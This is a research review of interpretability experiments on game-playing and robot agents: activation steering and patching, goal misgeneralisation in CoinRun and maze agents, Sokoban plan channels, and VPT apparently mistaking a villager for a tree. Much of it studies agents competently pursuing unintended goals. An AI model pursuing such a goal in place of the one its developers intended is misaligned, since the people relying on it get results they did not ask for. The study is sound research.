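Scores are better to work from than saved probabilities, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds 0.99999999 to 1. Language-model researchers usually measure differences between scores. Zhang and Nanda and *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) both recommend these differences over probabilities, partly because measuring probabilities can miss components that work against the correct answer.

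Compression could also explain why the probability of attacking recovered faster than the camera probabilities after the red frames. The attack score may have stayed disturbed just as long with little effect on the probability, since log-odds of 9 and 12 both give a probability above 99.98%.

### Steering VPT towards and away from attacking

Ablation removes activity, so it is poorly suited to showing what a network would do with more of it. Steering tests this by adding a vector to the activity. Researchers commonly record a layer's activity on inputs with and without some property, subtract one from the other, and add a multiple of the difference while the network runs.

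Jucys and colleagues used two images, one of a tree directly in front of the agent and one of a field without trees. They recorded the output $m$ of the first dense layer after the attention heads in layer 0, and then changed that output during play:

$$m' = m + 3\,(m_{\text{tree}} - m_{\text{field}})$$

The steered agent kept punching the air even with no trees around. It also lost some of its abilities. When the researchers subtracted the vector instead, the agent did not punch a tree right in front of it.

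The multiplier helps explain the damage. If the layer's output for the field image is at 0 on a line and its output for the tree image is at 1, adding three times the difference moves the field image's output to 3, and subtracting it moves the tree image's output to −2. Both are well outside the range between the two images, and the vector is still added when the agent is walking, digging or using a menu. With a multiplier of 1, the field image's output would equal the tree image's, which amounts to patching that layer. Jucys and colleagues tried multipliers from 1 to 10 and found that 3 worked best. A multiplier of 3 may have worked better than 1 because other routes through the network also carry information about whether a tree is there.

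They also found that steering failed if they multiplied the two images' outputs by different amounts. A simple explanation is that the outputs have much in common, since both images show a Minecraft landscape. Subtracting one output from the other cancels the common part only if the multipliers are equal. Three times the tree output minus twice the field output leaves one copy of the common part, which then distorts every frame.

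Punching the air is fairly good evidence that the vector promotes attacking, because random damage would be unlikely to produce such a specific and persistent action. Failing to punch a tree is weaker evidence, since a network that had stopped working might do the same. Adding random vectors of the same length would help distinguish a specific effect from general damage. Even then, the vector might not represent trees specifically, because the two images also differ in brightness, colour and how close the nearest object is, and the difference between their outputs includes all of this. Averaging over many pairs of images would reduce the influence of any one scene.

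### Steering robots

Researchers have taken steering further in vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Their experiments include several controls that the VPT trial lacked.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) changed the activity of individual neurons in the dense layers. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the network's activity, in proportion to how active the neuron is. They looked up which words each vector would promote if the model were producing text, and picked neurons associated with words such as "fast" and "slow". They then held those neurons at a constant high level during the task.

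In simulation, they tested OpenVLA on ten tasks, with ten rollouts per task for each setting. The arm moved 27.73% farther on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones. This comparison alone cannot show whether one group sped the arm up, the other slowed it down, or both.

They next fine-tuned another model, π0-FAST, to control a real arm, using demonstrations that varied in height or speed, with instructions that didn't mention these differences. Over ten rollouts per condition, activating neurons for "low" produced the lowest movements. In the speed test, the arm always carried out the unsteered model's actions while the researchers calculated what the steered model would have done, and activating neurons for "slow" gave the slowest calculated movements. Neurons for "high" and "fast" had little effect. Adding the words to the instruction did less than steering. Activating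 random neurons also had little effect, which shows that the effect of steering depends on which neurons the researchers choose.

These interventions hold the neurons at a fixed level regardless of how the robot responds. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead uses feedback to adjust the steering as the robot responds.

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, used the same kind of difference vector as the VPT trial, but averaged it over many examples. Their navigation model, AwareVLN, sometimes writes out its reasoning before choosing a movement. It did so in 12% of cases with its usual camera, but in only 3% with a fisheye lens mounted lower down. The researchers added the average difference between reasoning and acting directly, and compared it with random vectors across 306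 situations:

| Steering strength | Reasoning rate, difference vector | Reasoning rate, random vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 55% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 90% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 100% | 1.6% |

The vector clearly controls whether the model reasons. The real-world trials give less clear evidence that it helps a robot navigate. The robot first ran without steering and succeeded 37.2% of the time. When an operator saw it fail, the researchers switched steering on and let it continue, which raised total success to 74.4%. The percentages fit 43 trials, with 16 successes before steering and 16 more among the remaining 27. But those 27 runs also got a second chance at a moment a person chose. Giving some failed runs extra time without steering, or with a random vector, would show how much the steering itself contributed.

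A single vector may be too blunt for a whole task. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, compared successful and failed rollouts of the same robot model. Their method builds a matrix $C$ that preserves directions in which the activity varies a lot during successes but not during failures, and shrinks the others. It then replaces the activity $h$ with

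$$h' = (1-\beta)\,h + \beta\, C h$$

where $\beta$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. If $\beta$ is 0.3, a direction that $C$ removes completely keeps 70% of its original size. The method filters what is already there, whereas adding a vector can push the activity far beyond its usual range.

Miao and colleagues used 15 rollouts per task to set up the filter and 30 others to test it. On ten long kitchen tasks in simulation, the success rate of the model π0.5 rose from 43% to 80%. Adding a single difference vector raised it by only 4 percentage points. They deliberately used a partly trained version because the fully trained one rarely failed. The gain therefore shows how much unused ability the partly trained version had, not how much steering would improve the fully trained model.

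Grant and colleagues used patching across whole episodes to study what π0.5's activity represents. They recorded the model's activity during one task, then copied it back in at every step while the model faced a different scene with a different instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot followed the path from the original task. They conclude that the activity encodes positions in the workspace more than an idea such as "pick up the cup". However, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of an 18-layer component, so the new scene could have little effect on the movement. Some replay is therefore expected, whatever the earlier layers represent.

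In tests on a physical arm, the object was moved 10 to 15 centimetres after the recording was made. In all 50 rollouts, the arm still went to the recorded position and closed on empty air or another block. In SmolVLA, which combines vision and action differently, the copied activity determined the behaviour only 52.1% of the time.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) goes on to test whether a patching result predicts what a network can do without. In the robot model MolmoBot, the component that produces movements receives information from 36 layers of a vision-language model. The researchers copied activity through one connection at a time from a run in which the robot should reach for something elsewhere. Patching layer 24 alone moved the planned path more than half of the way towards the other object, and most other layers had little effect. They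 then built versions of MolmoBot with most of the connections removed and ran each on 3,000 simulated episodes:

| Connections kept | Training | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| All 36 | Original model | 46.9% |
| Layers 23–25 | Trained with only these | 46.7% |
| Layer 24 | Original model, briefly retrained | 44.5% |
| Layer 12 | Original model, briefly retrained | 17.8% |

Retraining can reroute information through the remaining connections, so these results do not prove that the original model relied only on layers 23 to 25. But the version with layer 12 had the same amount of retraining as the version with layer 24 and did far worse. The connection identified by patching therefore mattered for complete tasks, not just for the first planned movement.

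## Goal content: what it is for an agent to have a goal and where to look for it

Steering can make VPT punch the air, and patching can send a robot arm to the wrong place. Such experiments change what an agent does without establishing what it is trying to achieve. Part of the difficulty is that "the agent's goal" can mean three different things:

- its behavioural goal, the outcome that best predicts its choices when rival goals call for different actions;
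- its internal goal, a state inside the network that redirects the agent when a researcher edits it;
- its instructed goal, which someone supplies as input.

An agent's instructed goal can differ from its behavioural goal. If a user tells a robot to pick up a cup and it always picks up the nearest object, the cup is its instructed goal but not its behavioural one.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

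In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game. The player starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers placed it at random, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

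This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that fitted its training but is not the intended one. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

An agent that ignores the coin will often run into it anyway, so the failure can be missed if only the coin-collecting rate is measured. In *CoinRun* (2023), which tests a way to prevent goal misgeneralisation, an ordinary trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that moved right and jumped at random.

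Langosco and colleagues also gave a formal definition. It compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the record of what the policy did:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first, $p_{\text{agt}}$, treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function $R$. The second, $p_{\text{dev}}$, treats it as a device, a fixed rule $d$ for responding to each situation. $\eta(R)$ and $\eta(d)$ are the probabilities that the analyst assigns to each reward function and rule beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if the policy earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$.

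In a small grid world, this calculation gave a 0.9999 probability of being an agent to a policy that reliably walked to the goal's old location, but only 0.07 to one that had memorised a single route and got lost from a new starting point. The researchers acknowledge that the sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, so nobody could apply the definition directly to Minecraft.

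In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term in a way that covers systems trained without rewards and does not require the network to represent a goal. The model's behaviour in the new situation must fit some goal other than the intended one. The model must also have the skills that the intended goal requires, which they provisionally take to mean that it would succeed after a little further training. This second condition matters for VPT's attack on the villager because the agent may be unable to tell what it is hitting.

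One of their examples separates goal misgeneralisation from loss of skill. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and learned to do so by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of skill. Goal misgeneralisation appeared when they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent still moved around the obstacles as well as before, but it kept following the partner even though its observations showed that it was losing reward.

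The reward in this example was correct. If the designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for staying close to its partner, following the bad partner would have earned a high score, and the fault would have been in the reward. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish a badly specified reward, on which the agent scores well, from goal misgeneralisation, which makes the agent score poorly on a correct reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the two faults can also occur together.

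The remedies differ too. More practice at finding a way through unfamiliar levels would help an agent that gets stuck, but a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin would only do so more efficiently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes this point about agents that plan ahead, which can pursue the wrong goal more effectively when they better predict what their actions will do.

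### Environments that tell goals apart

Identifying a behavioural goal takes distinguishing environments, situations in which the intended goal and a rival call for different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give an exact version of this idea. Let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ if the true goal is $R$, and let $\tilde R$ be the rival goal. The level does not distinguish the goals if

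$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

In words, every policy that is best for the rival goal is also best for the true one. Suppose the true goal is for a mouse in a maze to reach some cheese, and the rival goal is for it to reach a corner. A level with the cheese in that corner does not distinguish the two goals. A level with the cheese on the only route to the corner does not either, because a mouse heading for the corner collects the cheese on the way.

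An agent may learn the rival goal even if training includes some distinguishing levels. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the rival goal perfectly and scores zero in all of those levels averages at most 0.01 below the best possible score. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score could therefore produce this policy. In experiments with ordinary training on randomly chosen levels, agents misgeneralised until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in two environments and about 1% in a third.

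Abdel Sadek and colleagues had more success with methods that repeat levels with high regret, where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all these methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing levels. However, the methods can repeat such levels only after finding or creating them.

Researchers can only design a level to distinguish between goals they have thought of. The CoinRun agents' goal might have been to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by letting agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and continued to the right.

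Evidence from the critic, the part of the trained system that estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning, suggested a different goal. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no detectable difference. A researcher who looked only at the critic would have concluded that the agent's goal was the wall. Looking for a goal in only one part of a network can therefore be misleading, because parts that were trained together can provide evidence of different goals.

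### Preferences among 24 objects

Most such tests compare two goals, but Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured how each agent ranked a large set of possible targets. They trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, in mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Twelve agents learned one goal each, and 96 copies of these agents then learned a second goal, making 108 agents in total.

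For the tests, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. Four colours and six shapes give 24 objects, and therefore 276 pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair.

Nothing in training required consistent choices. An agent could have preferred a cross to a ring, a ring to a diamond and a diamond to a cross. Brown and Young checked by giving each object a score $V$ for each agent, as in chess ratings:

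$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

A 200-point lead for object A, for example, means that the agent chooses it 76% of the time. Scores calculated from three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in an average of 89.7% of the remaining pairs, leaving out near-ties. This average covers a larger group of about 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

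A single ranking therefore predicts most of an agent's choices and describes its behavioural goal well. But the network may not contain a ranking, because an agent that moved towards whatever looked most like a cross would make equally consistent choices.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred other crosses to other red objects, although one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Langosco and colleagues found the opposite tendency in an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The two studies used different networks and objects, so neither result supports a general rule about shape and colour.

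Earlier goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still valued blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, that feature became more important and the new goal's other feature gained little. For example, an agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross, probably because going to anything red already earned the reward, so there was little left to learn.

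Brown and Young then built a model that predicts preferences from an agent's training history. It represents each object $x$ by a list $\phi_x$ with a 1 for each feature the object has and a 0 for the others. A fitted table of numbers, $M$, records how much training on one feature changes the value of another. If an agent starts with no preferences and trains on goal $g$, the value of object $x$ becomes

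$$v(x) = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi_x^\top M \phi_g}{\phi_g^\top M \phi_g}$$

where $\tau$, fitted at 0.698, reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. With the published numbers, training on a red cross gives these values:

| Object | $\phi_x^\top M \phi_g$ | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 12.57 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 7.87 | 0.90 |
| Red diamond | 3.66 | 0.42 |
| Reaching neither object | – | 0 |
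| Blue ring | −1.61 | −0.18 |

The model converts values into probabilities by exponentiating each value and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Given a blue cross and a red diamond, this agent would choose the cross 49% of the time, the diamond 31% and neither 20%. The blue ring shares no feature with the goal, but training still lowers its value, mainly because training on crosses makes rings less attractive.

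The full model predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs that were not near-ties. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77.3%, so earlier stages matter. A version that included every stage but ignored their order reached 87.1%, so order adds little on average.

These results come from one kind of network in one kind of maze, and each training history was run only once. They are still relevant to VPT, which imitated people for a long time before it received any reward. If early goals persist in VPT as they did in the mazes, its goals may depend as much on the videos as on the rewards for logs and pickaxes.

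### Editing the target in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) searched for an internal goal in one of the Langosco team's agents. The agent had learned to find cheese that was always in the top-right 5-by-5 area of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

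The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model using three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line distance mattered even after allowing for path length, so the agent seems to respond to cheese that appears close. Its behavioural goal thus depends on the maze's layout, which a fixed ranking of cheese and corner would not capture.

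A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that were active at the cheese's location. To test whether these channels affected the agent's choices, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze and checked whether the agent's most likely action changed where the routes split. Over 200 mazes, the action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

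They next raised the value at one point in one channel to 5.5. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner.

To compare methods, the researchers calculated the probability of each correct step on the way to a chosen square and took the geometric mean. In 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step averages rather than success rates, and at 0.647 per step, the chance of taking ten correct steps in a row is about 1%. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways they had not found.

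These edits meet the test for an internal goal because they redirect the agent. But they do so by changing where the network locates the cheese, and the agent responds much as it would to real cheese there. Its tendency to approach cheese rather than avoid it stays the same, and may lie in how the later layers use the channels. Another of the team's experiments fits this reading. Subtracting the difference between the network's activity with and without cheese made the agent less likely to seek the cheese, and it often acted just as if it could not see any. Adding the difference did not make the agent seek the cheese more.

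### Why a plan is not yet a goal

An agent may also represent the route it is going to take. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found such a representation in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

The network has 96 channels in its recurrent memory, each laid out like the game board. Taufeeque and colleagues classified 59 as path channels. A high value on a square in one of these might mean that a box there will later move right. The network builds its plan by extending paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and remove it. If two paths compete, the stronger suppresses the other.

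The researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network recompute them from the current screen. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced the share by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference. Rewriting the channels for box movements made the network take a different action, chosen by the researchers, in 86.3% of cases.

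This is strong evidence of a stored plan that guides the agent's actions. A goal, however, determines which plans are worth making. If a box blocks the planned route, an agent with the goal of covering a target should find another route to the same target. If the target moves, it should abandon its plan even if the plan is still feasible. Editing the plan changes how a box travels, but the network can then make a new plan for the original target. Writing a false target into the channels that represent target squares would be a better test of the goal, though, as with the cheese, it would change only the target's location.

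Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the values in these channels represent a plan and also measure how good each move is, since targets supply positive values, obstacles supply negative ones and the network follows the strongest path. On this view, the network is a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. They add that its learned values differ from the training reward, which subtracted 0.1 for every step, because the path channels do not record this penalty. The agent usually takes shorter paths only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this fact to make it take the longer of two paths.

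This argument blurs the line between plan and goal, because the same numbers both represent a path and help select it. But the preference for pushing boxes to targets comes from the fixed weights that start positive paths at target squares. The changing activity records which targets and routes are available in the current level.

### When the goal arrives as an instruction

Researchers know exactly what goal STEVE-1 has been given, but they still have to check that the agent pursues it. They can do this by comparing the two sets of action scores that Lifshitz and colleagues combine, one with the goal and one without it. The gap between them measures the instruction's influence at each frame. If every action has the same score either way, the instruction has no effect at that frame, even if the agent happens to be acting as instructed.

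A large gap does not guarantee that the agent has understood the instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined this difference in two robot models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They took 10,000 recorded moments from ten simulated tasks and left the camera images alone. They altered the instruction in one of five ways:

- replacing a word with a synonym;
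- using a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple";
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right";
- naming an object that was not in the scene;
- deleting the instruction.

They then estimated how much each layer of the component that produces movements contributed to the change in the model's output.

Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and to missing instructions, but comparatively little to instructions that named an absent object. In GR00T N1.7, naming an absent object had almost the same effect as using a synonym. A model that matched the noun to something in the scene should respond to these two edits very differently, because a synonym leaves the task unchanged while an absent object makes it impossible.

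The strong reaction to directions is harder to interpret because Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the movement in the original recording. A model that correctly went right when told to would look as wrong as one that became confused. They also relied largely on a fast approximation of patching. It agreed closely with exact patching for GR00T N1.7 (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09), so the estimates for individual layers of π0.5 are less reliable.

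Grant and colleagues had concluded that such models work almost entirely from vision, because copying in visual activity recovered nearly the same behaviour without an instruction. Wulff and Cangelosi consider the two findings compatible, since an instruction can change a model's calculations without changing whether it completes the task. In these simulated tasks, the layout of the scene may also reveal what the robot should do. An environment that distinguishes the effect of the instruction from that of the scene would use one scene with two equally feasible tasks and give the robot each instruction in turn.

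### Does VPT have a goal?

VPT has no instructed goal, and its behaviour is compatible with several behavioural ones. It usually begins by heading for the nearest tree wherever it starts, as it would if it were trying to make a diamond pickaxe, repeating whatever step people usually take next, or simply attacking trees. Different starting situations could separate these:

| Situation, with a tree nearby | Goal is a diamond pickaxe | Goal is the usual next step | Goal is attacking trees |
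|---|---|---|---|
| Empty inventory | Chops the tree | Chops the tree | Chops the tree |
| Four logs in the inventory | Crafts | Crafts | Chops the tree |
| Empty inventory, diamond pickaxe on the ground | Picks up the pickaxe | Chops the tree | Chops the tree |

Jucys and colleagues tested VPT in the situation with four logs, and it crafted in most episodes. This is good evidence against the idea that it only seeks trees. The situation with the pickaxe on the ground would separate the other two goals, but only if VPT can recognise the pickaxe and has learned that it can pick it up. If VPT ignored the pickaxe, researchers could apply Shah and colleagues' condition by checking whether a little extra training changed that.

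It is less clear whether VPT also has an internal goal. Its goal might be represented in activations that researchers could find and edit. Or the weights might only imply the goal, just as a set of rules for responding to each situation can lead to a result that none of the rules mentions.

There is a reasonable case that VPT represents its goal. The crafting-table pattern in head 3.3 lasts through several different actions that serve one purpose. STEVE-1 provides further support, because a little fine-tuning was enough to make VPT respond to a goal vector. This is easier to explain if the network already had states for activities like collecting wood that the vector could activate. The maze and Sokoban networks also developed editable representations of targets or plans, although nobody designed them to. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* uses a broad notion of represented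 goals that would cover such cases, since it includes implicit representations that function like explicit ones.

VPT's weights may only imply its goal. A maze-solving network has to represent the cheese's location because the cheese moves from maze to maze, but VPT's reward scheme stayed the same throughout training, so VPT never needed to track which final goal it had. It also could not hold a goal in memory for a whole episode. Its architecture limits any internal trace to about 25 seconds, so it would have to reconstruct the goal from the screen repeatedly. A rule such as "with a stone pickaxe in the hotbar, look for iron" would produce the same behaviour without representing diamonds.

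These arguments are partly about different things. The evidence for a representation concerns the current step, such as making a crafting table, which changes many times in an episode. The argument from constant training concerns the diamond pickaxe. VPT could well represent its current step while the goal those steps lead to is only implicit in its weights, and this combination fits the evidence best.

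Researchers could test whether VPT represents a step such as getting wood by recording its activity when it is about to look for wood, then copying that activity into a similar scene where it would otherwise craft. If the activity represents the step, VPT should search for a tree, walk around obstacles and chop it. Steering VPT towards attacking did not produce this behaviour, because VPT stood punching the air, which an agent trying to get wood would not do. For the diamond pickaxe, there is no contrasting activity to record, because VPT has never had another final goal. Researchers would first have to train copies of VPT towards different final goals, then look for differences in their activity while they are still chopping the same tree.

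## Category confusion: the villager attacked as a tree trunk

VPT sometimes attacks a villager, a computer-controlled Minecraft character, that is standing still under leaves. Jucys and colleagues conclude that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. They also call the case goal misgeneralisation, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal. The evidence that VPT makes this mistake is fairly good, but it is harder to establish whether VPT's goal is at fault.

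### From a guess to a test scene

The researchers went looking for this behaviour because they knew of similar mistakes. Image-recognition networks often identify an object by something that merely tends to appear with it, and male Australian jewel beetles try to mate with brown beer bottles. A Minecraft oak is a brown column under green leaves, and many villagers wear brown, so an agent could mistake a villager for a trunk.

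The first tests used villagers who happened to be standing under leaves in ordinary villages. VPT sometimes attacked them, but the villagers quickly ran away and the agent stopped trying to attack them.

The researchers then built a scene, called the villager-tree, in which the villager could not leave. They replaced an oak's trunk with a villager, kept leaves and logs above its head, and put four invisible barrier blocks around it, which also stopped the agent from coming any closer. VPT usually went up to the villager and punched it several times. In roughly 30% of episodes it killed the villager, which took about 20 punches.

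Under the game's standard rules, a creature that has just been hurt cannot be hurt again for half a second, so 20 effective punches take almost ten seconds. A log breaks after three seconds. In the fatal episodes, VPT therefore kept hitting the villager for about three times as long as it takes to break a log, without getting one.

In the episode used for the ablations, the agent turned to the logs overhead after only three to five seconds (the paper gives both "about 3 seconds" and "about 100 frames").

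The 30% figure applies to one trained network. *MultiSTEVE-1s*, a 2026 study of 140 fine-tuned versions of VPT, reports killing rates from under 5% to nearly 50% in one setting.

### A choice between two villagers

In another scene, VPT started equally far from two villagers under leaves, one to the left and one to the right. Jucys and colleagues ran it about 100 times. VPT went to the left villager in roughly half the runs and to the right one in the other half. In several runs it passed both and headed for trees farther away on the left, and once it turned around and walked away.

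The even split rules out a strong preference for one side, but it doesn't show which part of the scene attracted VPT, because both villagers had leaves above them. VPT normally goes to the nearest tree, and here it nearly always went to a villager rather than a real tree farther away. We would expect this if VPT responds to a villager under leaves as it does to a tree, whether because of the villager, the leaves or both.

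### Evidence from saliency, image features and the inventory

When VPT faced a real tree and a villager-tree together, saliency was slightly higher on the real tree. This is weak evidence that the network distinguishes the two, since the real tree might score higher just because more of its wood is visible.

Jucys and colleagues also looked at how the fifth convolutional layer responds to the villager-tree. They combined the outputs of many filters, reduced them to the three components that vary most, and displayed these as red, green and blue. The picture has no clear boundary between the villager and the tree, so they suggest the network may not separate the two well.

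A boundary that the network represents could easily be absent from this picture. Reducing many filters to three components discards most of the detail, which might include a difference between skin and bark. Layers after the fifth could still separate the two. A picture of a villager in front of a real trunk, or of two adjacent trees, would show how sharp boundaries usually are in this kind of display.

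One rollout gives more telling evidence that the agent treated the villager as a tree, even after it stopped punching. VPT normally opens its inventory after attacking a tree, presumably to craft with the wood. In this rollout, it opened its inventory after attacking the villager-tree, although the inventory was empty. An agent simply fighting a villager would have had no reason to do this.

The same rollout also suggests that VPT does not check whether it has obtained any wood before opening the inventory. A newly collected log normally appears in the hotbar, which is on screen throughout, and the hotbar was empty. VPT may just open the inventory after hitting something trunk-like for a few seconds. Counting how often it does this after attacking villagers, animals and trees would show whether this rollout was typical.

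### STEVE-1 and the village house

Jucys and colleagues also placed STEVE-1, the version of VPT that follows instructions, near a village house and told it to "chop trees". STEVE-1 ran to the house and spent several minutes destroying it. The researchers found this easy to trigger and suggest that such behaviour may be common.

Attacking the house is less clearly a mistake than attacking the villager, because many village houses contain the same log blocks as trees. An agent that had learned "chop trees" as "break logs" would be right to attack the walls. Repeating the trial with a house made entirely of stone would show whether STEVE-1 was targeting the logs.

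STEVE-1 is also not an independent second case, because any confusion about trees could have come from its starting weights. Lifshitz and colleagues tried several sets and got the best results, especially at crafting and chopping trees, from a VPT model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning.

One advantage of the trial over the villager scene is that researchers can change the instruction. If STEVE-1 also demolished the house when told to collect seeds, the cause would not be its interpretation of "chop trees".

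### Four explanations and the scenes that would separate them

At least four explanations fit the basic result:

- **Trunk:** VPT responds to a still, brown, upright shape under leaves as it does to a trunk.
- **Leaves:** leaves at close range are enough to make VPT attack whatever is below them.
- **Logs:** VPT is trying to reach the logs overhead, and the villager is in the way.
- **Hunting:** VPT is imitating players who attack creatures. Its training videos included such play, since the imitation-trained model of Baker and colleagues hunted animals and killed zombies.

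The scenes below would distinguish between them. Each entry gives a prediction of whether VPT strikes at the height of the villager's body, where a trunk would be.

| Scene | Trunk | Leaves | Logs | Hunting | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Still villager in brown, leaves and logs above | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same villager, leaves but no logs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
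| Leaves and logs with nothing beneath | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Still villager in brown, in the open | Less often | No | No | Yes | No |
| Still villager in purple, leaves and logs above | Less often | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brown column that is not wood, leaves and logs above | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Villager in brown, free to walk away | Until it moves | Yes, even after it leaves | Until it moves | Yes, and follows | Informally |

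(All four explanations accept that VPT chops ordinary trees.)

The paper reports results for the two scenes in which every explanation predicts the same result. It also describes informal attempts in villages, where VPT lost interest once the villagers ran. It does not include comparisons that would isolate the effect of the leaves, the clothing or the logs. For example, it describes the villager as brown but does not compare it with a villager in another colour.

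The existing evidence still makes some explanations less likely. If VPT was only trying to get the logs overhead, it could have looked up at once, but in the recorded episode it took several seconds to do so. The hunting explanation doesn't easily explain why VPT opened its inventory in one rollout, or why it stopped pursuing villagers that ran away, although VPT may just be bad at chasing.

*GROOT* (2023), which presents another Minecraft agent and compares it with VPT, gives another reason to doubt the hunting explanation. It reports that the version of VPT trained with reinforcement learning has lost most of its abilities beyond those used to get diamonds. But this finding is about how well the agent completes other tasks, and the agent could still have a habit of hitting creatures after losing the skill to hunt them.

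The recorded button presses could test the hunting explanation without a new scene. Players normally hold the attack button down to break a block but click once for each blow against a creature. VPT should therefore repeatedly press and release the button if it is imitating a fight, and hold it down if it is chopping.

The explanations can also be combined. VPT's saliency maps highlighted foliage more than trunks from a distance, so leaves may draw the agent over and the villager's brown shape may then prompt it to attack. This fits all the observations so far, but Jucys and colleagues' data would look much the same if the colour of the villager's clothes made no difference.

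### The argument for goal misgeneralisation

Suppose that the trunk explanation is right. Classifying the case as goal misgeneralisation then depends on three premises:

1. VPT keeps its skills in the villager scene.
2. It uses those skills to pursue a goal.
3. That goal is not the intended one.

The evidence for the premise about skills is strong. VPT crosses the terrain, stops within reach of the villager, aims at it and keeps hitting it. In the recorded episode, it then chopped real logs. VPT also seems to meet Shah and colleagues' condition that the agent can achieve the intended goal, since real wood was within reach and VPT was able to collect it.

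The premise that VPT is pursuing a goal is less certain. Shah and colleagues look for examples in which the agent does almost as well as possible at some non-trivial task. VPT leaves most villagers alive, so killing villagers is not such a task. "Hit whatever stands where a trunk would be" is a better candidate, because VPT approached the villager-tree in most episodes, but this could describe a simple reflex as easily as a goal.

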